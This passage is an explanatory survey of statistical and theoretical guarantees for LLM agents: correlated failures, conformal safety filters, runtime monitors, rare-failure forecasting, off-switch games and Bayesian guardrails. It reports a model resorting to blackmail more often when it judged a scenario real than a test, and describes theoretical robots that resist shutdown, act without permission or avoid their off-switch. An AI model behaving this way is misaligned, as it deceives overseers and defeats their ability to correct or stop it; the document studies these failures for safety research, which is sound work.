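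The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and other supporters objected that the students had not followed the method's disciplined development process. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the independence assumption and had never claimed that voting was useless. A better process may well leave fewer shared faults, but an engineer would still have to measure how many remain before multiplying the failure rates.

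Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985), why separate work doesn't produce independent failures. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. Two programmers who never communicate both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

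For example, suppose that 1% of inputs are tricky and each program fails on a tricky input with probability 10%, and never on others. The average failure rate is 0.1%, so if failures were independent, both programs would fail on one input in a million. The real rate is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000. The same variation in difficulty makes language model votes correlated.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory in 1989 to programs written by different methods. In their model, the variance is replaced by a covariance between the two methods' difficulties. This covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, so diverse versions can in principle fail together less often than independent ones. The measurements by Kim and colleagues suggest that language models are far from achieving this. A very different kind of second voter, such as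 a conventional program that checks the arithmetic, may be more promising.

### Chains of agents

In a chain, each agent works on the previous agent's output, and all of them have to succeed. Bhardwaj, in the same paper as the drift theorem, multiplies the success probabilities of the agents and of the handoffs between them. Five agents at 0.95 and four handoffs at 0.98 give

0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴ = 0.714

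The proof assumes that the agents' failures are independent as long as each receives acceptable input. Without that assumption, one can only add up the failure probabilities, which total 5 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.02 = 0.33, so the chain succeeds at least 67% of the time. The assumption raises the guarantee by only four percentage points here, and a cautious engineer could do without it. It matters much more in longer chains. For 20 agents at 0.95 with perfect handoffs, the product is 36%, while the bound without independence is zero.

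Bhardwaj warns that shared training biases would make the product too optimistic, but *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* states that positive correlation makes such figures too pessimistic. For a chain, the second statement is correct, because failures that occur in the same sessions leave more sessions free of failures. If five agents each fail in 5% of sessions and always fail together, a chain of them and a majority vote among them both succeed 95% of the time. If they instead fail independently, the chain succeeds 77% of the time and the vote 99.9%.

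A greater danger for a chain is that the 0.95 may have been measured on the wrong inputs. Suppose the second agent succeeds on 95% of a test set but on only 85% of what the first agent passes to it. The two agents then both succeed 81% of the time (0.95 × 0.85), not 90%. The cautious bound is wrong here too, because it also assumes 0.95 for the second agent.

The three-layer proposal avoids this with conditional probabilities. Its layers check an agent's plan against the user's instructions, then whether the surroundings are ones in which the agent may act, and then the execution itself. The probability that all three succeed is

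P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two)

This is true under any kind of dependence. But each factor now has to be estimated from runs in which the earlier layers worked, and the paper lists estimating these factors as an open problem. The steps of a run depend on one another, so standard sampling theory doesn't apply, and every estimate has to be redone when the company changes the model.

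Bhardwaj's benchmark tests whether the software detects problems, such as a missing credit score, at handoffs in a chain of three agents that processes loans. Its 50 scenarios are scripted and involve no live model, so they can't show whether real agents' failures are independent.

### The half-life of an agent

The product rule also has a continuous version. If an agent's chance of failing in the next minute of work, called the hazard, is the same throughout a task, its success rate halves with every additional stretch of a fixed length. Toby Ord proposed this model in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025):

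P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the half-life, and t is the time a skilled person needs for the task. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks. Its success rate reaches 80% only on tasks of up to 19 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of up to 52 seconds. Ord found that the model fit measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reasonably well on a set of mostly software tasks.

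The constant-hazard model predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 32% of the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR later measured smaller ratios. For GPT-5, in August 2025, the two lengths were 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes, and the model predicts 44 minutes for the shorter one. For Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, they were 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes, and the model predicts 93 minutes for the shorter one. The second result is weaker evidence against the model than the gap suggests, because the 95% interval for the longer length ran from under 2 hours to over 20 hours, and its lower end would imply 35 minutes. But both agents deviate from the prediction in the same direction, failing more often on short tasks than their results on long ones would suggest.

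Varying difficulty could also make the hazard seem to decline with task length, even if it were constant within each task. If some tasks of every length are very hard for an agent and others are easy, the hard ones cause failures even among short tasks, while the easy ones keep the success rate up among long tasks.

For safety, the shape of the curve matters most at high success rates, where there is the least data. A constant hazard fitted to the longer of METR's two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 implies 99% success on tasks of up to four minutes. A Weibull curve, a standard alternative that lets the hazard fall, can pass through both figures, and it implies 99% success only on tasks of up to about two and a half seconds. Both numbers are extrapolations, so a company that needs 99% reliability should test short tasks directly.

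The hazard may even rise within a single run. Sinha and colleagues found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that models' accuracy per step fell as a run went on, partly because earlier mistakes in the context made new ones more likely. But Meyerson and colleagues found in MAKER's single-step tests that error rates stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. Each of those calls started with a fresh context, so earlier mistakes could not affect later calls. A constant hazard is therefore more plausible for a system built this way than for an agent that keeps its whole history in context.

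Engineers can check this by running an agent many times on the same task and measuring, at each stage, the share of runs with no errors so far that fail next. They should measure each task separately, since pooling easy and hard tasks could hide a rise in that share within every task.

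## Guarantees drawn from test samples

A company can avoid assumptions about single steps by testing whole runs and basing its guarantee on the results. The bound from 300 clean trials is a guarantee of this kind for an agent's overall failure rate. Engineers also want rules for individual cases, such as which actions an agent may take alone and which a person must approve. Conformal prediction sets such a rule from a sample of past cases. It assumes only that the past cases and the next one are exchangeable, so it doesn't need a model of the agent.

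### A threshold from 19 unsafe refunds

Suppose an agent proposes refunds and a second model gives each proposal a risk score from 0 to 1. The company wants to pay low-scoring refunds automatically, but to let through at most a share δ = 0.1 of the unsafe ones. It collects n = 19 past refunds that auditors judged unsafe, whose lowest scores are 0.31, 0.42 and 0.47. It then calculates k = δ(n + 1), rounded down, which is 0.1 × 20 = 2. The threshold is the kth smallest score, 0.42. The software pays any refund that scores below 0.42 and sends the rest to a person.

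*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) states the guarantee for filters of this kind: if the 19 scores and the score of a new unsafe refund are exchangeable, the new refund gets through with probability at most δ. The proof uses the fact that exchangeability makes every order of the 20 scores equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank. It falls below 0.42 only if it is the lowest or second lowest of the 20, which happens with probability 2/20, or 10%. Ties can only lower this probability. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) explains that most of conformal prediction follows from such basic facts about exchangeability.

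The guarantee holds however poor the scores are, but with random scores the company would have to review about 90% of its safe refunds as well. The rule needs at least 9 unsafe examples, because with fewer, k is zero and every refund goes to a person. For δ = 0.1%, the minimum is 999.

### An average over calibration sets and cases

The 10% is an average over all the sets of 19 refunds that the auditors might have collected. Once the company sets its threshold at 0.42, the share of unsafe refunds that get through is a fixed number, which may be higher than 10%. If the cases are independent and no scores tie, the share exceeds 10% for 42% of possible calibration sets and 20% for 8% of them.

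The guarantee also averages over kinds of cases. Suppose 90% of unsafe refunds involve forged receipts and 10% involve hijacked accounts, and the software pays 3% of the first kind and 73% of the second. The average is 10%, which meets the guarantee, but the rule blocks only 27% of the unsafe refunds involving hijacked accounts. The company could set a separate threshold for each kind if it had at least nine unsafe examples of each.

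Averages can also hide changes within a run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' stated confidence with their results in runs of up to 50 steps. Pooling all the steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs.

### Certificates sorted by premise

*Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios* (Zhang and Kang, AAAI 2026 workshop) sorts certificates for agents by their statistical assumptions. If runs are independent and come from one distribution, standard inequalities bound the average risk. If runs are only exchangeable, conformal prediction bounds the risk of the next run. If runs depend on one another but the dependence fades with time, a sliding window of recent runs gives an approximate bound.

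The classification is useful, but the published bounds don't match the formulas. Zhang and Kang tested a coding agent on 1,200 problems and labelled 14.2% of its programs unsafe. For independent runs, their simplest formula gives an upper bound of 18.1%, but their table lists 17.1%. Their conformal formula takes the 95th percentile of labels that are 0 for a safe program and 1 for an unsafe one. More than 5% of the labels are 1, so the percentile is 1 and the bound is vacuous, but the table lists 15.4%.

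### Stopping runs that are likely to fail

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses a calibration sample to decide when to stop an agent mid-run. A verifier model scores each step. The software estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one, and stops the run if this ratio crosses a threshold. To set the threshold, it takes the highest ratio that each successful calibration run reached and computes a high quantile of these maxima. The guarantee on false alarms, meaning stops in runs that would have succeeded, therefore holds however long a run lasts.

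This guarantee is stricter than the one for refunds. With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the software stops at most a share α of successful runs. This requires enough successful calibration runs, n, that (1 − α)^n ≤ δ. Under the paper's division of the error budget, an overall false alarm rate of 5% requires at least 116 successful calibration runs.

E-valuator was tested with three agents on six sets of mathematics problems and questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the allowed false alarm rate was 40%, meaning that up to 40% of successful runs could be stopped. E-valuator stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's raw scores stopped 84% of failing runs but also 60% of successful ones.

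This guarantee limits only false alarms, so software that never stopped a run would satisfy it. The share of missed failures usually matters more for safety, and Sadhuka and colleagues point out that swapping the roles of successful and failed runs would control that share instead. They divided each dataset at random into calibration and test runs, which makes the runs exchangeable by construction. The experiments therefore support the method but provide no evidence that an agent's future runs will resemble its past ones.

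### Dependence within and between runs

An agent's actions change its later inputs, so the steps of a run are not exchangeable. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) avoids this problem by treating a complete run as one case. The steps may then depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable. The software combines risk scores for document retrieval, tool use and the final answer, and sets a threshold so that accepted failures make up at most 8% of all runs.

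One test, based on SQuAD, a public set of reading questions, made retrieval harder after calibration. A threshold based only on the final answer let through failures in 31.7% of runs, while one based on the whole run let through almost none. Most of the study's data are synthetic. The guarantee also limits accepted failures only as a share of all runs, including those the software refuses. In one stress test, the software intervened in 85% of runs, so the 8% limit would have allowed more than half of the accepted runs to fail. Measured failures were far fewer, at 0.3% of all runs after the change.

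Treating runs as units doesn't help if many of them attempt the same few tasks. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) wanted to let a judge, a model that decides whether an agent's run succeeded, reject runs without human review while keeping its error rate within a budget, with 95% confidence. On 512 web-browsing runs covering 32 tasks, a method that assumes independent runs let the judge reject 98% of them with an error budget of 20%. When they resampled the tasks, the error rate exceeded the budget in 17.5% of the resamples, more than the 5% that the guarantee allows. They could not reproduce the failure in simulations where they knew the true error rate, so this is evidence about one collection of runs. Only 16% of the runs succeeded, so even a judge that rejected every run would have stayed within the budget.

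Methods with exact guarantees for grouped runs certified nothing on any of the seven collections. Gan and colleagues' method resamples whole tasks. With an error budget of 10%, it let a small trained judge reject 30% of tool-use runs and 59% of runs on live websites, and the judge's error rate on held-out tasks stayed below 4%. But the method relies on an approximation that improves with the number of tasks, so its guarantee is not exact for a finite sample.

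### Changes between testing and use

Runs can also affect each other. If a refund agent writes notes in customer records, later runs read those notes. The filter changes the agent's behaviour too, because an agent that gets a refusal may propose a slightly different refund. If each attempt at an unsafe refund had an independent 10% chance of passing the filter, one would get through within five attempts 41% of the time.

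Customers may learn which claims the company pays without review and submit more of them. The provider may update the model, changing the proposals, the scores or both. An attacker who finds an unsafe refund that scores below 0.42 can submit it repeatedly, and the 10% guarantee doesn't limit how often this will succeed, because it applies only to refunds drawn at random from the distribution that produced the calibration cases.

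In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) measured how badly a guarantee can fail when the data change. The system Li tested classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack, giving at each stage a set of possible labels that should include the right one. Across 12 combinations of models and tasks, both sets contained the right label for 92.7% of cases on average, against a target of 90%. Li then used classifiers calibrated on one dataset to label traffic from another. In all 12 tests, the sets missed the right label every time, even though one classifier's best guess was right for 78% of cases.

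Between 96% and 100% of these sets were empty, because no label reached the required confidence. An operator can notice empty sets without knowing the right labels. If the system sent a person every case that didn't have exactly one possible label, people would have to review nearly all the traffic, which would be expensive but hard to overlook.

Models may also act differently because they recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) placed Claude Opus 4 in a scenario at a fictional company, where it resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it stated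 that it was being tested.

The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so something else may explain part of the difference. If the beliefs explain all of it, a failure rate measured in tests that the model recognises would be too low by a factor of more than eight.

### How much coverage a change can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a bound on the damage. Coverage is the probability that a conformal rule gets a new case right, for instance by stopping an unsafe refund. In their method, the engineer gives each calibration case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, and uses a weighted quantile as the threshold. Then

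loss of coverage ≤ (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ)/(1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Each dᵢ is the total variation distance between the probability distribution of the whole sequence of cases and its distribution after case i and the new case swap places. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping two cases doesn't change the distribution, so every dᵢ is zero and so is the loss. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

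Suppose a company has 999 calibration cases, 900 from before a model update and 99 from after it, and the update moved the distribution by a distance of 0.1. With equal weights, the loss is at most 2 × 0.1 × 900/1,000, or 18 percentage points, so a filter designed to pass 10% of unsafe refunds might pass 28%. Giving the old cases a weight of 0.1 lowers the limit on the loss to 9.5 points, and giving them no weight lowers it to zero. Reducing their weight also makes the threshold less precise, because the old cases contribute less to it.

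The company knows the weights and the number of cases, but not the distances, because they depend on the distribution of a future case. Later data can show that a distance is large. If 30% of old scores and 45% of new ones exceed 0.5, the distance is at least about 0.15, apart from sampling error. It is harder to show that a distance is small, because the distributions may differ in a way nobody has checked. A company with enough labelled new cases to estimate the distance well could just recalibrate on those cases. Barber and colleagues therefore recommend the method where people have prior knowledge of how the data change, such as gradual drift.

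Opoku and Banahene tried to estimate a similar bound from data. In their stress test, the median allowance for drift and sampling error was 0.675, more than eight times the target risk of 0.08. They present this figure as a warning that the calibration data no longer support a strong claim, not as a guarantee.

Adaptive conformal inference instead adjusts the threshold after each observed error. This controls the long-run average error without assuming exchangeability, but it needs timely feedback about which decisions were wrong. The error rate can still be very high for a week even if the long-run average is good.

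### Testing exchangeability during use

Conformal methods can also test exchangeability as cases arrive, by ranking each new score among all the scores so far. If the cases are exchangeable, a new score lands in the highest tenth 10% of the time, whatever the earlier ranks were. The test bets against exchangeability with an imaginary capital of 1, which it doubles when a score lands in the highest tenth and multiplies by 8/9 otherwise. Since 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, the capital doesn't grow on average as long as the cases are exchangeable.

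By Ville's inequality, which Sadhuka and colleagues also use, the probability that such a capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If an alarm sounds when the capital reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, no matter how long the test runs.

Larger changes set off the alarm sooner. Suppose the software has a large pool of earlier scores, and an update causes 20% of new scores to land in the highest tenth. The logarithm of the capital then grows by about 0.044 per case, so the capital takes about 67 cases to grow from 1 to 20. If the share rises to 50%, this takes about 10 cases. If the share rises only to 12%, the capital tends to shrink, and this bet will probably never detect the change. A bet designed for a change that small would need about 1,400 cases.

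The capital also shrinks while nothing is wrong, so after 200 stable cases, detecting the rise to 20% would take about 230 cases instead of 67. Engineers can restart the test regularly, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. The alarm sounds only after the agent has handled the cases that set it off. It responds only to scores, so it would miss an update that made the agent propose unsafe refunds if the scores stayed the same.

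### Failures too rare to find by testing

Some failures are so harmful that even one in a million runs would be too many. Two papers from 1993 explained why testing can't establish very low failure rates for aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered a maximum failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or about one failure per 10 billion hours. At that rate, the first failure would take more than a million years on average to appear on one computer, or 114 years on 10,000 computers running in parallel.

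Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an engineer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, treating all values as equally likely, and then observes t hours without a failure, Bayes' rule gives a probability of t/(t + s) that the next s hours will also pass without one. The software has only an even chance of running for as long again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability of a billion more is about one in a million. Greater confidence has to come from strong evidence available before the test.

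Language model agents are easier to test in one respect, because thousands of copies can run at once. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is at most one in a million runs takes about 3 million independent runs without a failure. At ten minutes each, these would take one copy about 57 years, or 1,000 copies about three weeks.

The harder part is finding 3 million separate tasks that represent real use, and judging the results. If a judge raised a false alarm once in 1,000 runs, people would have to check about 3,000 runs. If it missed half of the real failures, the test would need twice as many runs. A safety test needs a limit on how often the judge passes a dangerous run. The certificates of Gan and colleagues don't solve this problem because they mainly limit how often the judge rejects a successful run.

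### Forecasting from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to learn about failures that a test is too small to show. Even when a model refuses a harmful request, it often had some probability of complying. Researchers can calculate the probability of a specific harmful answer from the model's token probabilities. The highest such probability among the test queries indicates how close the test came to a failure.

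The forecast assumes a particular shape for the tail, meaning the most dangerous queries. A query that produces the harmful answer with probability p has the score ψ = −log(−log p). Jones and colleagues assume that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls in a straight line as ψ rises. This is a Gumbel tail, one of the three types that extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, allows under fairly general conditions. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

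Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 typically has a p of one in a million, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Under the Gumbel premise, −log p for the most dangerous query shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries, and here that factor is 2/3. The forecast p is then 0.2% for the most dangerous of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the most dangerous of 100,000.

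Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000 for models in the Claude 3 and 3.5 families. For misuse, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across their forecasts of the worst query, the method underestimated the value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a log-normal distribution. The forecasts are accurate enough to help developers decide where to look for problems, but they are not upper bounds on the risk.

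The straight line can fail if a rare kind of query behaves unlike all the others. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains a phrase that makes the model comply every time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including such a query. If the test doesn't include one, the line would still predict a 1.7% probability that the model complies with the worst of 100,000 queries, but a sample of that size would probably contain a query with the phrase, for which the probability is 100%.

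The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues sampled both from the same generator and note that even data from a trial release can't account for changes over time.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory to forecast the worst query, and tests the method on 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each. The researchers randomly assigned 30% of these 7,725 queries to the test sample and 70% to simulated use. If they assigned each paraphrase separately, nearly every request appeared in both groups, which makes forecasting easier than for new requests. Keeping all paraphrases of a request in the same group, or fitting the tail to one month's real queries and forecasting the next month's, would be a harder test.

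## Theorems about ideal reasoners whose beliefs include the truth

Some theorems derive an agent's behaviour from the way it reasons rather than from tests, which reveal little about failures too rare to appear in them. These theorems assume an ideal agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They also assume that the agent's beliefs don't rule out the truth. The best known concerns whether an agent will let people switch it off.

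### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or defer. To defer, the robot proposes the action and lets a human either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility, but only the human knows what the action is worth.

Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its options are then worth:

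acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
switching off: 0
deferring to a human who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

According to the theorem, deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the robot's other options, because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, even if it is 99% sure the action is good.

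If the human gives the wrong answer at rate q, deferring is worth 6 − 14q. The advantage ends at q = 3/7, or about 43%, and above that the robot switches itself off. A robot wrongly certain that the action is worth +10 values acting at 10 and deferring at 10(1 − q), so it acts without asking whenever q is above 0. If the original probabilities are right, acting is worth −2 on average, while deferring to a human with a 10% error rate is worth 4.6.

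Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version, that a robot certain of the utility has reason to defer only to a perfectly rational human. They don't think a robot should always defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows too little about what people want is of little use.

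### Misleading answers and private information

In the first example, the worst result of human error is that the robot switches itself off, because acting has a negative expected value. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers an assistant that expects its action to go well. It may book a hotel whose value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a user who always answers correctly is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5. If a share ε of answers are misleading, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. It would also book without asking if the act of asking reduced the value by more than 0.5.

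Neth grants that ignoring the user can be sensible if the assistant's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. If deference depends on the assistant's initial beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get the beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

An AI may also have reason to bypass a perfectly rational human when each knows something the other doesn't. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the AI knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

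| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user should allow the code only on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. If the AI runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, the average is 1.75. Under the best joint strategy, therefore, the AI acts without permission half the time. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less.

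The original game also lasts only one round. The forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends it to 100 rounds. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the game. In the longer game, a robot told to switch off after proposing one action has reason to stay on and propose another. The post fixes this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", so that an instruction to switch off implies that no other action is worth proposing.

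### A robot with a sign error

So far the robot's beliefs about the human's utility have mostly been correct, if incomplete. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops that assumption. In its examples, the robot has a formula for the human's reward with one unknown, θ, which it infers from the human's instructions. The formula contains an error in 10% of cases, and the robot doesn't consider that possibility.

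The unknown θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The true reward is 2 − 52θ for a risky action, so either 2 or −50, and 1 for a safe action. The faulty robot believes that the risky action's reward is 2 + 52θ, so either 2 or 54. It prefers this action whatever it learns about θ, so no instruction can change its choice. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and these cases contribute 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the average reward. The other cases contribute at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the average is negative whatever the human says. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot still expects more reward from continuing than from obeying.

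Carey tries several repairs. If programmers hard-code the robot to obey the button, the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. This yields 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route on which the button doesn't work, it takes that route and the loss returns. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would have received by continuing makes it indifferent to shutdown, and it will then avoid the button for a trivial gain, such as being able to reuse the button's parts.

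Checking the robot's predictions against human behaviour can also miss the fault. Carey describes a robot that represents two different actions as one. It therefore predicts the human's choices perfectly, but it always performs the worse of the two actions.

The earlier theorems assume correct beliefs about θ and the reward, so they don't cover these robots. As a remedy, Carey proposes a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for people to verify. Even if the rest of the system has the wrong reward formula, initial beliefs or list of actions, it must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one. Verifying the module would be easier than ensuring these incentives, since the robot that avoids its button does so even though the button works.

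### Whether small errors are enough to worry about

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left misspecified models to future work. One of them, Stuart Russell, later answered a related objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in an exchange in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell argued that a robot could become certain of a terrible utility function only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero. He also argued that if the robot's function differed from the true one by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the achievable utility, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky replied that any rule people can currently write down would lead the robot to values far from human ones. He added that the robot would stop deferring once it expected to get no more useful evidence,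 even if it was still uncertain.

Russell's point holds if the error is small for every outcome. If two utility functions never differ by more than ε, maximising the wrong one loses at most 2ε. But Carey's sign error changes the value of one outcome by 104, from −50 to 54. Russell and Carey therefore disagree about how large real designers' errors would be, which the off-switch theorem can't settle.

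A comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* calls misspecification a deeper problem than human irrationality. An irrational human is mostly harmless if the robot knows how the human errs. In the first example, a robot that knows q is 0.5 switches itself off and gets 0, while a robot that wrongly believes q is 0 defers, expecting 6, and gets −1.

### A bound on harm from several theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, put the ideal reasoner outside the agent, as a guardrail that blocks actions with too high a chance of harm. Their work is part of a programme called guaranteed safe AI. The guardrail uses a list of theories, each of which gives probabilities for the observations and for harm. Every theory starts with a prior weight. Bayes' rule multiplies this weight by the probability that the theory gave to the observed data,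 then rescales all the weights to add up to 1, which gives the posterior weights.

Suppose that four theories make these predictions about a proposed action:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1% | 0.006 |
| B | 0.30 | 5% | 0.015 |
| C | 0.08 | 40% | 0.032 |
| D | 0.02 | 90% | 0.018 |

The weighted average is 7.1%, but if C is true, the real risk is 40%. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a theory that is cautious but plausible.

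If observations are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, the guardrail can use the theory with the largest product in the last column, here C. The theorem guarantees that once there is enough data, the true chance of harm is no higher than this theory predicts. The true theory eventually has the largest weight, so any theory with a larger product must predict a higher chance of harm. However, the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. If D were true, the 40% from C would be too low, and the operator couldn't tell from the theorem that it was too early to rely on the bound.

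An agent's observations usually depend on its earlier actions, and then the true theory may never get the largest weight. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. The proof applies Ville's inequality to the number 1/(posterior weight of the truth), whose expected value never rises. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a share α of the total for itself and all those above it. It then uses the highest chance of harm predicted by any theory it kept. The bound is

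true chance of harm ≤ highest chance among the theories kept

and it holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α < δ × (prior weight of the truth). For the four theories above, α = 0.1 keeps A and B and gives a bound of 5%. Lowering α to 0.05 adds C and gives 40%, and lowering it to 0.01 adds D and gives 90%.

Both theorems require the true theory to be on the list with a prior weight above zero. A weight of zero stays at zero whatever the data, and no positive α can then satisfy the condition. A small prior weight requires a small α. With 1,024 theories that start out equally likely and δ = 5%, α must be below 1/20,480, so the guardrail has to take account of theories that the data have almost ruled out.

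Two candidates for the true theory may also fit the data equally well. A theory of when harm occurs and a theory of when the system records harm make the same predictions until the recording fails. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating tampering with the records as a harm in itself, so that the guardrail can block the first attempt.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game with ten actions. A hidden string of ten binary digits determined the average reward for each action, so there were 1,024 possible theories. The game ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold, and otherwise after 25 turns.

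With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Intermediate values of α performed about as well as the simple weighted average. The theorem guarantees nothing for any α above 1/1,024, because δ would have to be greater than 1.

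One guardrail in the comparison used the true theory. It still allowed many explosions when it accepted actions with a risk of up to 10%, since 25 actions at 10% each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The risk limit for each action has to be much lower than the risk an operator would accept for the whole run.

The researchers drew the hidden string from the same 1,024 possibilities that the guardrail considered, so the truth always had nonzero prior probability. The experiment therefore shows how conservative the bounds are when the premise is true, but not what happens when it is false.

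### Growing confident in a false theory

An appendix to the paper gives an example of a false premise. Someone tosses a fair coin, and an observer considers only two theories, that heads come up 70% of the time and that they come up 30% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3, so the odds depend only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. A difference of four gives one theory a posterior weight of 97%.

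The probability that the difference is at least four is 76% after 100 tosses and 98% after 10,000. So more data make the observer more likely to be confident, even though both theories are false and the observer will keep switching between them forever.

Now suppose heads means harm. When safe outcomes outnumber harmful ones by four, the theory that predicts 70% harm has a weight of only 3%. A guardrail with α = 0.05 drops that theory and estimates the risk at 30%, when the true risk is 50%.

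When one false theory fits independent data better overall than the others, the posterior concentrates on that theory, which can still be badly wrong about harm. Suppose that half of an agent's customers ask for refunds and that one case in 1,000 ends in harm, whether or not the customer asks for a refund. One theory has the right refund rate but a harm rate of one in 10,000. The other has the right harm rate but a refund rate of 60%. After 1,000 cases, the odds typically favour the first theory by more than 100,000 to one, because refund requests provide far more evidence than rare harms. The guardrail would then underestimate the risk of harm by a factor of ten.

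Researchers can try to include the truth by giving the agent a very large set of theories. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) assumes a universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable theory. It proves that the agent's own optimising policy won't cause any given simple-to-describe event before a trusted mentor has caused it. But nobody can compute a universal prior exactly, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work.

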